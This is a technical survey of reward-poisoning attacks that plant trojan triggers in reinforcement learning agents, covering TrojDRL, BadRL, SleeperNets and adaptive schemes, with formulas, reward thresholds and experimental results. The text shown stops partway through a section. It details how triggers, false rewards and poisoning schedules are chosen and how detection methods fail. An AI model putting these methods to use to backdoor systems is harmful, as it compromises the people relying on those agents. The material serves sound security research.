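# Static and adaptive reward poisoning for planting trojans in reinforcement learning agents

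## How false rewards plant a hidden behaviour

In reinforcement learning, a computer program called the agent receives an observation at each step, picks an action and gets a numerical reward. Training adjusts the agent to increase its total reward over time. Engineers have applied the method to video games, robots, self-driving, stock trading and the fine-tuning of language models.

A reinforcement learning agent learns to repeat behaviour that earns rewards, so a person who can falsify those rewards can influence what it learns. In a trojan attack, also known as a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, the trigger, to a small share of the training observations and falsifies the rewards around those steps. The attacker aims for an agent that takes one chosen action whenever the trigger appears and does its ordinary job well the rest of the time. In *TrojDRL*, Kiourti, Wardega and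 colleagues (2019) presented what they believed to be the first such attack on deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network makes the agent's decisions.

Suppose an attacker wants an agent driving a simulated car to turn right whenever a small checkerboard sign is in view, even on a left-hand bend, where turning right takes the car off the road. In a similar real experiment, described in *SleeperNets*, Rathbun, Amato and Oprea (2024) stamped a six-by-six-pixel checkerboard on a car-racing agent's images. They chose "Turn Right" as the action to plant because one wrong turn easily sends that car into a spin.

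### Returns and values

The usual model of such a task is the Markov decision process, $M=(S,A,R,T,\gamma)$. $S$ is the set of states (for the car, what its camera shows) and $A$ is the set of actions. $R(s,a,s')$ is the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$ and arriving in $s'$, and $T(s,a,s')$ is the probability of arriving there. "Markov" means that this probability depends only on the current state and action. The discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(s,a)$ that it takes action $a$ in state $s$.

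The return from step $t$ is the discounted sum of everything the agent earns from there on:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

Murphy (2025) calculates in *Reinforcement Learning* that, with $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 fifteen steps ahead counts as 0.86. With $\gamma = 0$, the agent would consider only the next reward.

The state value $V_\pi(s)$ is the return that an agent can expect from state $s$ if it follows $\pi$. The action value $Q_\pi(s,a)$ is the return it can expect if it takes $a$ first and follows $\pi$ afterwards, and the difference $Q_\pi(s,a)-V_\pi(s)$ is the advantage of $a$. The Bellman equation ties each state's value to the values of the states that come after it:

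$$V_\pi(s)=\sum_{a}\pi(s,a)\sum_{s'}T(s,a,s')\,\big[R(s,a,s')+\gamma V_\pi(s')\big]$$

Suppose the car earns a reward of 1 for every step on the road, and leaving the road ends the episode with a reward of 0. With $\gamma=0.9$, every state has a value of 10 if the car always stays on the road, since $10 = 1 + 0.9\times 10$. On a left-hand bend, steering left is worth 10 and steering right is worth 0.

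Under the equation, a false reward also changes the agent's estimates for the states that lead to it, just as a real reward does. In Murphy's example, an agent walks along a corridor of three squares with a reward of 1 at the far end, no reward elsewhere, and $\gamma=0.9$. After the first episode, the agent's estimate for stepping forward is 1 in the last square and 0 in the others. The estimate for the middle square rises to 0.9 after the second episode, and the estimate for the first square rises to 0.81 after the third.

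### From recorded rewards to a changed policy

The deep Q-network (DQN), one of two training algorithms that recur in this literature, trains a neural network to estimate $Q$. It stores the state, action, reward and next state from each step in a replay buffer, draws random batches from that buffer, and moves $Q(s,a)$ towards $r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')$. The agent mostly takes the action with the highest estimate. Raising the stored $r$ for one action raises its estimate, so the agent picks it more often. When the algorithm next replays the preceding step, the higher estimate also enters that step's target.

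Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, which Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017) introduced, keeps no long memory. It runs the current policy for a fixed number of steps and estimates from the record how much better each action did than expected:

$$\delta_t = r_t+\gamma V(s_{t+1})-V(s_t),\qquad \hat A_t=\delta_t+(\gamma\lambda)\,\delta_{t+1}+(\gamma\lambda)^2\delta_{t+2}+\dots$$

Here $V$ is a learned estimate and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, gives later steps less weight. (The error $\delta_t$ is unrelated to the trigger, which the attack papers write as a plain $\delta$.) PPO then raises the probability of actions with a positive $\hat A_t$ and lowers the probability of the others. A clipping rule removes the incentive to move an action's probability more than a set fraction, typically 20 per cent, from its old value, which tends to limit how far one batch of data can shift the policy.

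Adding an amount $x$ to the recorded reward at step $t$ raises the advantage estimate for that step by $x$, and the estimate for the step $k$ places earlier by $(\gamma\lambda)^k x$. With $\gamma=0.99$ and $\lambda=0.95$, an action taken ten steps before the false reward still receives more than half of it as credit. Kiourti and colleagues point out that, because the agent trains on advantages, giving every action the same bonus would only make the state seem more valuable, so the false rewards have to differ between the wanted action and the others.

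### The trigger and the attacker's two aims

Formally, the trigger is a function $\delta$ that adds the pattern to a state. The set $S_\delta=\delta(S)$ contains the triggered states, and all other states are benign. The attacker wants the agent to take the target action $a^+$ in every triggered state. For the car, $\delta(s)$ is the camera image $s$ with a checkerboard in it, and $a^+$ is "turn right".

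The mathematical results assume that no triggered state can occur naturally, so that $S_\delta$ and $S$ do not overlap, and that each triggered state comes from exactly one benign state. Rathbun and colleagues say that the first assumption can be relaxed in practice as long as natural states that resemble triggered ones are rare during training. Their own triggers satisfy it. For a wheeled robot with 16 distance sensors, they set four readings to show objects in front, behind, left and right at once, in an environment that contains only one such object. For an agent that trades Bitcoin, they added a yes/no input that is always "no" in ordinary data. They note that altering a real price instead might have made the target action the correct one. Most work on reward poisoning uses single-step patches, but triggers can also be spread over time. The classification in *BehaviorGuard* (2026) includes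 sequential triggers, such as a run of actions over four consecutive steps.

Write $\pi$ for the policy of a cleanly trained agent and $\pi^+$ for that of the poisoned one. The attacker wants to achieve both of these:

$$\text{attack success:}\quad \max\;\mathbb{E}_{s\in S}\big[\pi^+(\delta(s),a^+)\big]$$

$$\text{benign value:}\quad \min\;\mathbb{E}_{s\in S}\big[\,|V^{M}_{\pi^+}(s)-V^{M}_{\pi}(s)|\,\big]$$

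The first measure is the average probability that the agent takes the target action when the trigger is present in the state. The second is the average gap between the poisoned and clean agents' values in the true environment $M$, without the trigger. A poisoned car that turns right into a ditch at every checkerboard, but otherwise drives as well as the clean one, scores perfectly on both.

This pair of formulas, from the 2024 paper, differs slightly from the 2019 version by Kiourti and colleagues, whose second aim was to minimise the agent's return when the trigger is present. The difference matters when the target action does little harm, as in the Bitcoin task, where the agent can correct a bad trade the next day. The 2019 version also required that the trigger barely change a clean agent's performance, to distinguish planted behaviour from an existing weakness. The 2024 formulas drop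 this condition, so a success rate is most informative when compared with the rate at which a clean agent takes the same action.

Experiments also measure these attacks differently from the formulas. Rathbun and colleagues estimate the attack success rate by running an ordinary episode, adding the trigger to every observation and averaging the probability of the target action, so the estimate covers only the states the agent visits, not all of $S$. They report benign return, often as a percentage of a clean agent's return, instead of the value gap in each state. When actions are continuous, such as steering angles, an agent will almost never choose $a^+$ exactly, so *Beware Untrusted Simulators* (Rathbun, Lin and colleagues, 2026) replaces the probability with the distance between the action taken and the target.

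### The poisoned decision process

Analysts describe the attack as a swap. The victim means to train an agent on $M$, and the attacker's changes to the data amount to training it on another decision process, $M'$, which has the triggered states added. Let $\bar s$ be the benign state underlying $s$ (the same state, if $s$ has no trigger). After any transition, the next state carries the trigger with probability $\beta$, the poisoning rate:

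$$T'(s,a,s')=(1-\beta)\,T(\bar s,a,s'),\qquad T'(s,a,\delta(s'))=\beta\,T(\bar s,a,s')$$

The two lines add up to the true probability $T(\bar s,a,s')$. The road, the car and the effect of the steering wheel stay the same, and only the picture changes. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2025), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, formally require this of the attacker for steps that start in a benign state. They also require rewards for steps between two benign states to keep their true values, arguing that an attacker who edits training data can neither rewrite the simulator nor change real-world physics. They place no such limits on steps that start in a triggered state, and some attacks take advantage of this.

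The attacker must still choose the false rewards so that any policy that is optimal in $M'$ meets both aims. Because the victim's algorithm seeks the highest return, training then pushes the agent towards such a policy. The guarantees of success in this field's papers apply to the optimal policy of $M'$, and experiments are needed to show whether a neural network trained with PPO gets close to that policy.

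Static reward poisoning fixes the false rewards in advance, usually at $+c$ for the target action and $-c$ for any other. If the checkerboard appears on the left-hand bend, turning right, the target action, gives $c$ and ends the episode. Steering left gives $-c$ but keeps the car on the road. With $\gamma=0.9$, the rest of the drive is worth $0.9\times10=9$ (ignoring the small chance that the checkerboard appears again soon), so turning right has the higher return only if $c > 9-c$, which means $c$ must exceed 4.5. With $\gamma=0.99$, the rest of the drive is worth 99, and $c$ must exceed 49.5.

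Adaptive reward poisoning, which many papers call dynamic, computes each false reward from an estimate of the agent's current values. In the simplest form, the attacker starts with a reward of 1 for the target action and 0 for any other, then subtracts the discounted value of the next state to cancel the effect of later rewards. Turning right is then worth 1 and steering left $-9+9=0$, and turning right stays ahead for any discount factor. However, the recorded reward for steering left is $-9$, while the task's true rewards are 0 and 1.

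The false rewards also change the values of benign states. Under the static scheme with $c=5$, a triggered state on the bend is worth 5 to an agent that turns right, while the same state without the sign is worth 10. At a poisoning rate of 0.5 per cent, the rate Rathbun and colleagues used for their car-racing agent, the value of ordinary driving under the Bellman equation for $M'$ is about 9.8 instead of 10, if every triggered state has these payoffs. This changes no decision here, because steering left on a clear road is still worth much more than going into the ditch. Where two benign actions have similar values, a shift of this size could reverse their order and make the agent worse at its ordinary task. Some schemes therefore also adjust the reward on the step just before a triggered state, so that the false rewards don't affect the values of earlier states.

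### What the attacker can see, and when

An attacker with step-by-step access intervenes between the agent and its environment during an episode. At step $t$ the attacker sees the state, decides whether to add the trigger, sees the agent's action and must set the reward immediately. An attacker with after-episode access reads the full record of states, actions and rewards, then alters chosen steps before the training algorithm uses them. The papers call these the inner-loop and outer-loop threat models. The difference matters particularly for adaptive poisoning, because the attacker can estimate values directly from the rewards that followed each step in a finished episode. Static poisoning uses a fixed $\pm c$, so it doesn't need these estimates.

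Rathbun and colleagues argued in 2024 that after-episode access is no more intrusive than step-by-step access, since in both cases the attacker has broken into the machine that runs the training. The 2026 paper, which has the same first author, treats after-episode access as more intrusive because it often requires malware that can read and write the training machine's memory. The second view seems more useful because it accounts for attackers who never reach that machine, such as the developer of a simulator, who can act only step by step. Such a developer may be unable to see rewards, let alone change them, because many robotics simulators return only the next state and the victim's own code computes the reward.

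Kiourti and colleagues had already made a different distinction, between a strong attacker who can also change the agent's actions during training (such as a cloud provider hired to do the training) and a weak one who controls only the states and rewards that reach the agent. They expected the weak attacker to need more care because the client can watch the training directly in that case.

### Two costs and three kinds of stealth

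Although papers often describe the attacker's "budget" as one quantity, the poisoning budget in the 2024 paper is only $\beta$, the share of training steps that carry the trigger. The constant $c$, which affects the size of the false rewards, is set separately, so an attack can have a tiny budget and very large false rewards. Comparisons should therefore list reward size, meaning how far a false reward lies from the true one, separately from the budget. Reward size must also be judged relative to the task, since $c$ ranges in the same set of experiments from 0.05 for Bitcoin trading to 40 for merging on a simulated highway. Lowering $\beta$ leaves the agent more clean data for learning its ordinary task, but gives the false rewards fewer chances to plant the hidden behaviour.

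"Stealth" is defined even more loosely. In the formulas above, it means normal benign return, which the training party can check by comparing the agent's scores with those of a clean run. It can also mean that the attacker altered few steps, which matters to someone inspecting samples of the training data, or that the false rewards are plausible. In 2019, Kiourti and colleagues asked for all three, including that false rewards stay within the normal range, but most later work formalised only the first. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato acknowledge that the relevant definition depends on the application, and they use the benign-value formula because it is the most established.

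They then add a separate condition on the reward range. Let $L$ and $U$ be the smallest and largest rewards that the true environment can give. A check that flags any reward below $L$ or above $U$ raises no false alarms and does not reduce the agent's performance. In the driving example, it would catch the static bonus of 5 and the adaptive penalty of $-9$ the first time either appeared, no matter how normally the car drove or how low the poisoning rate was. Many training set-ups also routinely clip or rescale rewards, which can remove most of a false reward even if no one is looking for one.

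## A fixed bonus for the target action, 2019 to 2023

The first trojan attacks on deep reinforcement learning used simple static rewards. In TrojDRL, the 2019 attack by Kiourti and colleagues, the attacker sets the reward to 1 when the agent takes the target action in a triggered state and to −1 when it takes any other action. These values are the same in every state and every game, and throughout training.

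### How TrojDRL works

The victims were agents learning to play Atari 2600 video games, a standard test bed in which the agent sees the screen and the score supplies the reward. They trained with an actor-critic algorithm, which uses two neural networks: an actor that picks actions and a critic that estimates the state value $V$. The version under attack comes from *Efficient Parallel Methods for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2017) and plays many copies of a game at once. After a short run of steps, the program works backwards through the rewards to find the return $G_t$ from each step, using the critic's estimate for whatever happens after the run ends. It then subtracts what the critic expected:

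$$G_t=r_t+\gamma G_{t+1},\qquad \hat A_t=G_t-V(s_t)$$

Like PPO, the program makes an action more likely when $\hat A_t$ is positive and less likely when it is negative.

The trigger is a grey square, three pixels by three, in the top left corner of the screen, where nothing happens in the game. The attacker stamps it on the newest frame at regular intervals throughout training. In the main experiments, the attacker poisoned 20,000 of 80 million states, or 0.025 per cent. Kiourti and colleagues call this schedule open-loop because the attacker fixes it in advance, regardless of what the agent has learned.

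The strong version of the attack also overrides the agent's actions. The attacker forces the target action in half of the triggered states and a different action in the other half, so the training record holds about 10,000 examples of each. In the weak version the attacker changes only the reward, setting it to 1 or −1 depending on the agent's action. This works only if the agent sometimes picks the target action by itself. In the game Breakout, which has four actions, an agent that moves at random early in training does so about a quarter of the time.

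### Why the attacker also needs a penalty

A uniform bonus cannot make the agent prefer the target action, and a little algebra shows what a penalty for the other actions adds. Let $p$ be the probability that the agent takes the target action in a triggered state, and leave later rewards aside for the moment. With rewards of 1 and −1, the state is worth $p-(1-p)=2p-1$, and the advantages are:

$$A(a^+)=1-(2p-1)=2(1-p),\qquad A(\text{any other action})=-1-(2p-1)=-2p$$

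At $p=0.25$, the target action has an advantage of 1.5 and every other action has −0.5, so both kinds of sample push the policy toward the target action. As $p$ approaches 1, the target action's advantage falls to zero and the policy stops changing.

If the attacker forces the target action in every triggered state and always gives a reward of 1, the critic soon learns to predict 1. The advantage of the target action then shrinks to zero, and because the agent never takes another action in those states, it has no evidence that the alternatives are worse.

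A milder variant would give a reward of 1 for the target action and leave the true reward, usually 0 in Breakout, for the others. The advantages would then be $1-p$ and $-p$, which still favour the target action. But the two rewards would differ by 1 instead of 2, so a smaller difference in later rewards would be enough to reverse the agent's preference. An attacker who wants to keep rewards between −1 and 1 cannot make up for this with a bigger bonus, but can double the gap by giving −1 for the other actions.

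In the conference version of the paper, published in 2020, Kiourti and colleagues tested the attack on Breakout without the penalty, and it failed. (The printed pseudocode calls the reward function only when the agent has taken the target action, which would never produce a −1. The text and this experiment leave no doubt that the penalty belongs to the attack.)

They also built an untargeted attack, which deliberately uses the uniform bonus. The attacker replaces the action in each triggered state with a random one and always sets the reward to 1. The agent learns that all actions are equally good when the square appears, so its play becomes nearly random. This attack needed more data, between 80,000 and 320,000 triggered states depending on the game.

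### What the experiments found

The 2019 version covers six games: Breakout, Pong, Q*bert, Space Invaders, Seaquest and Crazy Climber. Agents trained under the targeted attack chose the target action 99 to 100 per cent of the time when the trigger was present, and their scores were similar to those of clean agents when it was absent.

To measure the damage, the experimenters picked a random moment in a game, put the trigger in every state from then on, and counted the states until the agent lost a life. The 2020 version gives the averages for five of the games, along with the points the agent gained before losing the life. The clean agents in the table saw the same trigger.

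| Game | States until a lost life: strong / weak / clean | Points gained: strong / weak / clean |
|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 24 / 27 / 822 | 1 / 1 / 250 |
| Q*bert | 34 / 35 / 570 | 70 / 658 / 7,890 |
| Seaquest | 33 / 40 / 274 | 10 / 7 / 220 |
| Space Invaders | 75 / 140 / 221 | 2 / 13 / 161 |
| Crazy Climber | 423 / 483 / 664 | 0 / 0 / 13,870 |

The weak attacker did almost as well as the strong one, except in Space Invaders, where the agent survived about twice as long under the weak attack. A tampered game would therefore be nearly as dangerous as a dishonest training provider. In Crazy Climber, the time until a lost life hardly distinguishes the attacked agents from the clean one, because the standard deviations exceed 400 states. The scores do distinguish them, since the attacked agents stayed alive but gained no points.

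The 2019 version directly measures ordinary play in Breakout. Without the trigger, agents lasted an average of 660 states after the strong attack, 621 after the weak one and 613 after clean training. The spread was between about 360 and 470 states, too wide for these averages to reveal a modest loss of skill.

The timing of the poison mattered as much as the amount. When Kiourti and colleagues put 20,000 triggered states in a single block at the start, middle or end of training on Breakout, the attack failed each time, but it worked when they spread the same number evenly. When they raised the number to a million, 1.25 per cent of the data, the agent could not learn the game. The fixed reward therefore had to recur throughout training to maintain the trojan, but rarely enough for the agent to learn the ordinary task.

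To see whether a defender could detect the attacks, the researchers tried methods from image classification, none of which used the rewards. Activation clustering, which sorts training samples by the network's internal activity, found no separate group of triggered states among the many clean ones. Neural Cleanse, which searches a trained network for a small pattern that forces one particular output, recovered a patch close to the real trigger after the targeted attack but not after the untargeted one.

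### Why rewards of 1 and −1 looked normal

TrojDRL's false rewards did not obviously stand out because the paper used rewards normalised to between −1 and 1, as Atari researchers routinely did. *An Adaptive Clipping Approach for Proximal Policy Optimization* (2018) notes that OpenAI Baselines, a public library of training code, by default clipped the reward for any action in an Atari game to −1, 0 or 1. Clipping does no harm in Pong, where no real reward lies outside that range. However, *Learning values across many orders of magnitude* (2016) objects that in Ms. Pac-Man it hides the difference between a pellet and a ghost worth at least four times as much.

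Clipping helps this attack because it leaves the false rewards unchanged and keeps real rewards from exceeding the false bonus. Even the largest prize in the game counts as 1. However, Breakout never takes points away, so its true lower bound $L$ is 0, and a check against that game's own bounds would flag every −1 penalty that the attack depends on.

### Other triggers, much the same idea

Other early work varied the trigger and the task more than the reward rule. *BAFFLE* (2022) surveys attacks on agents that walk mazes, on a traffic-control system where the attacker's own car triggers the planted behaviour by speeding up or slowing down, and on two-player games where an opponent triggers it with a sequence of legal moves. Wang, Javed and colleagues introduced the last of these in *BACKDOORL* (2021). They objected that earlier methods had to alter an agent's observations at will, which confined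 them to simple systems such as Atari games. They planted the behaviour by imitation learning, in which an agent copies recorded play, so their attack doesn't show how large a false reward must be.

### BadRL chooses where to poison

Cui, Han and colleagues (2023), in *BadRL*, kept the fixed rewards and asked which states deserve them. A trigger at the opening of a Breakout game, they argue, wastes effort, since nothing that the agent does there decides whether it wins or loses. They wanted to spend the poison on states where the target action does the most harm, and they measured this with what they call the attack value:

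$$V_A(s)=Q^*(s,\pi^*(s))-Q^*(s,a^+)$$

$Q^*$ is the action value under the best possible policy $\pi^*$. The attack value is therefore the return that the agent loses by taking the target action once and following $\pi^*$ afterwards. In the paper's example, the attacker wants the paddle to stay still when it should move right. If the ball is far away, the agent can stand still for a step, then move right and still catch it, so the attack value is close to zero. If the ball is about to land, the agent misses it by standing still.

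During training, the attacker considers only states in which a chosen action, such as moving right, would be correct. The attacker keeps a running list of these states' attack values, adds the trigger when the current state ranks in the top $k$ per cent, and stops when the budget runs out. In the strong version, the attacker also alternates between forcing the target action and forcing other actions, much as in TrojDRL.

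The attack requires an estimate of $Q^*$, which the attacker gets by practising beforehand on a simulator of the clean task for as long as necessary. Cui and colleagues call the attack black-box because the attacker need not know the victim's learning algorithm. Rathbun and colleagues argue that it assumes much more than this label suggests, because the attacker needs full access to the victim's task, which a company training on a private task is unlikely to grant. The objection is weaker for Atari, where the simulator is available to anyone, than for a trading system or a warehouse robot.

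BadRL uses its estimate of $Q^*$ to choose where the trigger goes, but not to set the poisoned rewards. Its bonus $c$ is the smallest positive reward in the game, and its penalty is $-c$. If that reward is 5 points, the bonus is 5 and the penalty −5 in every chosen state, whether the target action loses the agent 3 points there or 300. Cui and colleagues chose this over TrojDRL's universal value of 1 to disturb the reward function as little as possible, and they report that it was enough in their experiments.

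Yet the attack value is very nearly the amount that the payment has to outweigh. As with the car on the bend, the gap between the two payments must exceed the return lost by taking the target action. When neither action would have scored on that step, this means

$$2c>V_A(s)$$

This treats the values of later states as unchanged, which is reasonable when triggers are very rare. The attacker selects the states with the highest $V_A$, where a fixed bonus is most likely to be too small. BadRL could have used $V_A$ to set the size of the reward, but it uses it only to rank states.

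The paper also proves that a policy meeting both of the attacker's aims exists, assuming that triggered states never occur naturally and that each targeted state has a single best action. The proof builds a new decision process that swaps the effects of the target action and the best action in triggered states, so the target action earns the reward and leads to the next state that the best action would have brought. If standing still caught the ball whenever the trigger appeared, an agent would learn to stand still. Under BadRL, however, the ball still drops, and the attacker only gives a fixed bonus or penalty of $\pm c$. The theorem therefore does not show that $c$ is large enough.

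### What BadRL achieved, and with which part

The experiments covered Pong, Breakout, Q*bert and Space Invaders, with 30 test episodes for each of five random seeds. At poisoning rates of 0.002 to 0.003 per cent, roughly a tenth of those in the original TrojDRL experiments, BadRL reached an attack success rate of 100 per cent in all four games. Benign return was 94 per cent of a clean agent's in Q*bert and at least 99 per cent in the other three games. At the same rates, TrojDRL succeeded 99 per cent of the time in Pong but only 27 per cent in Breakout, 35 per cent in Q*bert and 16 per cent in Space Invaders. The comparison shows how quickly TrojDRL's success rate falls with less poisoned data. It doesn't contradict the 2019 results, which were obtained at the higher poisoning rates.

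The success rates also cover only the states where BadRL's attacker shows the trigger at test time. These are the states with a high attack value, which in Breakout made up 0.47 per cent of all states. Rathbun and colleagues later put the trigger in every observation.

BadRL's savings may not come only from its choice of states, because the attacker also tunes the trigger pattern instead of using a plain square. The tuning makes the updates from triggered samples point in a similar direction to those from clean samples, so later training is less able to erase the planted behaviour. Cui and colleagues tested variants on Breakout, one without forced actions and one with a hand-made trigger. Each cell gives the benign return as a share of a clean agent's, then the attack success rate.

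| Variant | 0.3% poisoned | 0.03% poisoned | 0.003% poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full attack | 24% / 100% | 97% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| No forced actions | 53% / 100% | 96% / 82% | 99% / 88% |
| Hand-made trigger | 0.2% / 100% | 84% / 93% | 98% / 4% |

With a hand-made trigger, the attack succeeded 4 per cent of the time at the lowest poisoning rate, even though it still used carefully chosen states and forced actions. Most of the reduction in poisoned data therefore seems to come from the tuned trigger. Neither variant combines a tuned trigger with randomly chosen states, so the contribution of the attack value has not been measured. The left-hand column also shows a danger in concentrating the attack on critical moments. At 0.3 per cent, well below the 1.25 per cent at which TrojDRL damaged the agent's play in Breakout, every version of BadRL badly damaged the agent's ordinary play.

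Tuning also affected detection. Neural Cleanse, which had found TrojDRL's square, identified the wrong parts of the screen when Cui and colleagues ran it on their Breakout agent. They did not report checking the rewards either.

### Why Atari was a lenient test

In most Atari states, one wrong action does the agent little harm. A paddle that stands still for one step can usually catch up, and even losing a ball does not end the game. Kiourti and colleagues mention that about 20 states pass between paddle hits in Breakout. Suppose that each hit breaks one brick for a reward of 1, that $\gamma=0.99$, and that the next brick is ten steps away. The agent's discounted future rewards are then worth about 5. If losing the ball delays them all by 40 steps, they are still worth about 3.3. This loss is smaller than the gap of 2 between the false rewards, so the target action still has the higher value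 even when it loses the ball.

The agent loses the full 5 from a lost ball only on its last life, where the fixed bonus should be too small to make up for the loss. TrojDRL's agents still took the target action nearly every time. This is probably because a neural network doesn't learn each state separately, so it generalizes from the thousands of states where taking the target action in response to the grey square was worthwhile to the few where it isn't. Success rates of this kind are real, but they depend on those unfavorable states being rare.

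The 2019 tests made the attack look more effective than it would have with a single trigger. In Breakout, the trigger stayed on for an average of 24 states before the agent lost a life, about as long as the ball takes to return to the paddle. When Rathbun and colleagues repeated the attacks in 2024, they found Breakout and Q*bert "highly susceptible" to poisoning and concentrated instead on driving, robot navigation and Bitcoin trading, where both older attacks did worse.

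## Fixed and adaptive rewards in attacks without a trigger, 2020 to 2022

The first proofs comparing fixed and adaptive false rewards concern attackers who use no trigger. Such an attacker picks a policy, written $\pi^\dagger$, and wants the agent to follow it all the time, even if the agent can no longer do its ordinary task. Rathbun and colleagues call this a policy replacement attack. In the earlier example, the attack would succeed if the car learned to steer into the ditch on every left-hand bend, with or without a checkerboard.

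### An attacker who watches the agent learn

Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, divided these attacks by what the attacker looks at. Their victim uses Q-learning in its simplest form, a table with one estimate $Q(s,a)$ for each state and action. The agent takes the action with the highest estimate, except that with probability $\varepsilon$ it picks one at random. The attacker sits between the agent and its environment and adds an amount $x_t$ to each reward, never more than $\Delta$ in either direction. The table then moves a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards the poisoned target:

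$$Q(s_t,a_t)\leftarrow(1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\big(r_t+x_t+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s_{t+1},a')\big),\qquad |x_t|\le\Delta$$

In a non-adaptive attack, $x_t$ depends only on the transition (the state, the action and the next state). In an adaptive attack, it also depends on the agent's learning progress, here its current table. Zhang and colleagues assume that the attacker knows the environment and the learning algorithm, and can read the whole table at every step.

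Static poisoning is a special case of non-adaptive poisoning. A static attacker uses the same $\pm c$ everywhere, while a non-adaptive attacker may use a different amount for each transition, as long as that amount stays the same throughout training. Later papers use the terms differently. The "adaptive target attack" in *Black-Box Targeted Reward Poisoning Attack Against Online Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2023) penalises every non-target action under one modified reward function, so it is non-adaptive by the 2020 definition.

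Zhang and colleagues measure an attack by the number of steps at which the agent's table still disagrees with $\pi^\dagger$ in at least one state that matters to the attacker, and they call the attack feasible if the expected total is finite. This standard is demanding because the agent must have the right preference in all of those states, even the ones it rarely visits.

### How large the change must be

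An attacker who adds $\Delta$ to every reward eventually raises every estimate by $\Delta(1+\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots)=\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and no other sequence of changes can push an estimate further. So the estimate for the best action can fall by at most $\Delta/(1-\gamma)$, and the estimate for a rival can rise by at most the same. If the best action leads by $g$, the attacker cannot reverse the order when

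$$\Delta<\frac{(1-\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

Zhang and colleagues apply this bound with two values of $g$. When $g$ is the smallest lead in any state, the agent ends up with the correct policy whatever the attacker does. When $g$ is the largest lead that $\pi^\dagger$ has to overturn, the attacker cannot make the agent follow $\pi^\dagger$ in every state, though it may still make the agent choose wrongly in some.

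For the opposite guarantee they construct a fixed attack. The attacker decides what the final table should look like, with the target action's estimate raised by $\Delta/(1+\gamma)$ and every other action's estimate lowered by as much. It then works backwards through the Bellman equation to find the rewards that would produce this table. Each reward changes by at most $\Delta/(1+\gamma)+\gamma\Delta/(1+\gamma)=\Delta$, so the attack stays within its limit. It overturns a lead of $g$ whenever

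$$\Delta>\frac{(1+\gamma)\,g}{2}$$

The upper threshold is 19 times the lower one at $\gamma=0.9$ and 199 times at $\gamma=0.99$. On the car's left-hand bend, where steering left is worth 10 and steering right 0, the formulas give thresholds of 0.5 and 9.5. The exact threshold for that bend is about 0.91. The attacker can lower the reward for every later step on the road and raise the reward for leaving it, so steering into the ditch becomes the better choice once $\Delta>10(1-\Delta)$.

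Based on the lower threshold, Zhang and colleagues advise designers to choose rewards that leave a large gap between the best action and the others. Multiplying every reward by ten raises the threshold tenfold, but that only helps if the attacker's limit doesn't grow with the rewards.

### Why a fixed reward can be slow

Their running example is a corridor of five squares with the goal at the right-hand end. Each move costs 0.1 and reaching the goal pays 1. A clean agent always walks right. The attacker wants it to walk right everywhere except in the leftmost square, where it should walk left into the wall. With $\gamma=0.9$, walking right from that square is worth about 0.385, and bumping into the wall once before setting off is worth about 0.247. The lead of 0.139 reproduces the thresholds that the paper reports:

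| Largest change allowed | What follows on the five-square corridor |
|---|---|
| Below 0.0069 | The agent ends up with the correct policy |
| 0.0069 to 0.132 | No guarantee for either side |
| Above 0.132 | The constructed fixed attack succeeds eventually |
| Above 1 (found by simulation) | The fast adaptive attack runs without hitting its limit |

Fixed rewards can take a long time to work. The agent starts next to the goal, and the attacker wants it to prefer walking right in every square on the way to the left end. The fixed rewards that teach this also keep the agent away from the left end, the one square where it still has something to learn. With $\varepsilon=0.1$, it steps left against its preference only one time in twenty. The recursion in the paper's appendix gives an average of about 8,000 steps before the agent first reaches the left end, and about 153,000 if the corridor has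 one more square. Each further square multiplies the wait by roughly 19, so the wait grows exponentially with the number of states.

An adaptive attacker avoids this problem by changing the rewards it gives as the agent learns. Zhang and colleagues' Fast Adaptive Attack works on one state at a time, beginning with the one farthest from the start. In the corridor, the attacker first makes left the preferred move in every square, which draws the agent to the far end. There it teaches the agent to walk into the wall. It then teaches the agent to prefer right in the next square, and so on back to the start. The order matters because an agent that had already learned to go right in the second square would rarely reach the first.

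At each step the attacker reads the table and adds just enough to the reward to put the wanted action ahead. Suppose the agent has walked into the wall, and without interference its estimate for left would become 0.25, while its estimate for right is 0.39. To put left ahead by 0.01, the attacker must raise the new estimate by 0.15. Because the table moves only a fraction $\alpha$ towards each target, the attacker has to add $0.15/\alpha$ to the reward, which is 0.17 when $\alpha=0.9$ and 1.5 when $\alpha=0.1$. The slower the agent learns, the larger the false rewards must be. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the attacker needs on average no more than 2.2 visits to a state to set the agent's preference there.

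The guarantee for this attack assumes that $\Delta$ is large enough never to get in the way. For $k$ target states, episodes of at most $H$ steps and a longest expected travel time $D$ between two states, the expected cost is at most

$$\frac{|A|}{1-\varepsilon}\Big(kH\,|S|+D\,\big(|A|/\varepsilon\big)^{k}\Big)$$

where $|S|$ and $|A|$ are the numbers of states and actions. The bound is exponential in $k$. With two actions and $\varepsilon=0.1$, every additional target state multiplies the second term in the brackets by 20. Zhang and colleagues therefore claim polynomial cost only when the number of target states grows no faster than the logarithm of the number of states, and they work this out for grid worlds, where $D$ is at most of the order of $|S|^2$. The corridor itself falls outside the guarantee, because there the attacker cares about every square.

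The other half of the comparison, that non-adaptive attacks "require exponential steps", is weaker than the abstract suggests. The theorem gives an upper limit on the number of steps one particular fixed attack needs, and an upper limit can't show that an attack is slow. The corridor calculation does show an exponentially long wait for an agent that already prefers to walk right, but no theorem in the paper rules out a faster fixed attack.

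### What the experiments found

The evidence against fixed schemes therefore comes largely from the experiments. Zhang and colleagues searched for better attacks by training the attacker as a reinforcement learning agent whose action is the change to the reward. They used TD3, a standard algorithm for continuous actions, and trained the attacker once with access to the victim's table and once without.

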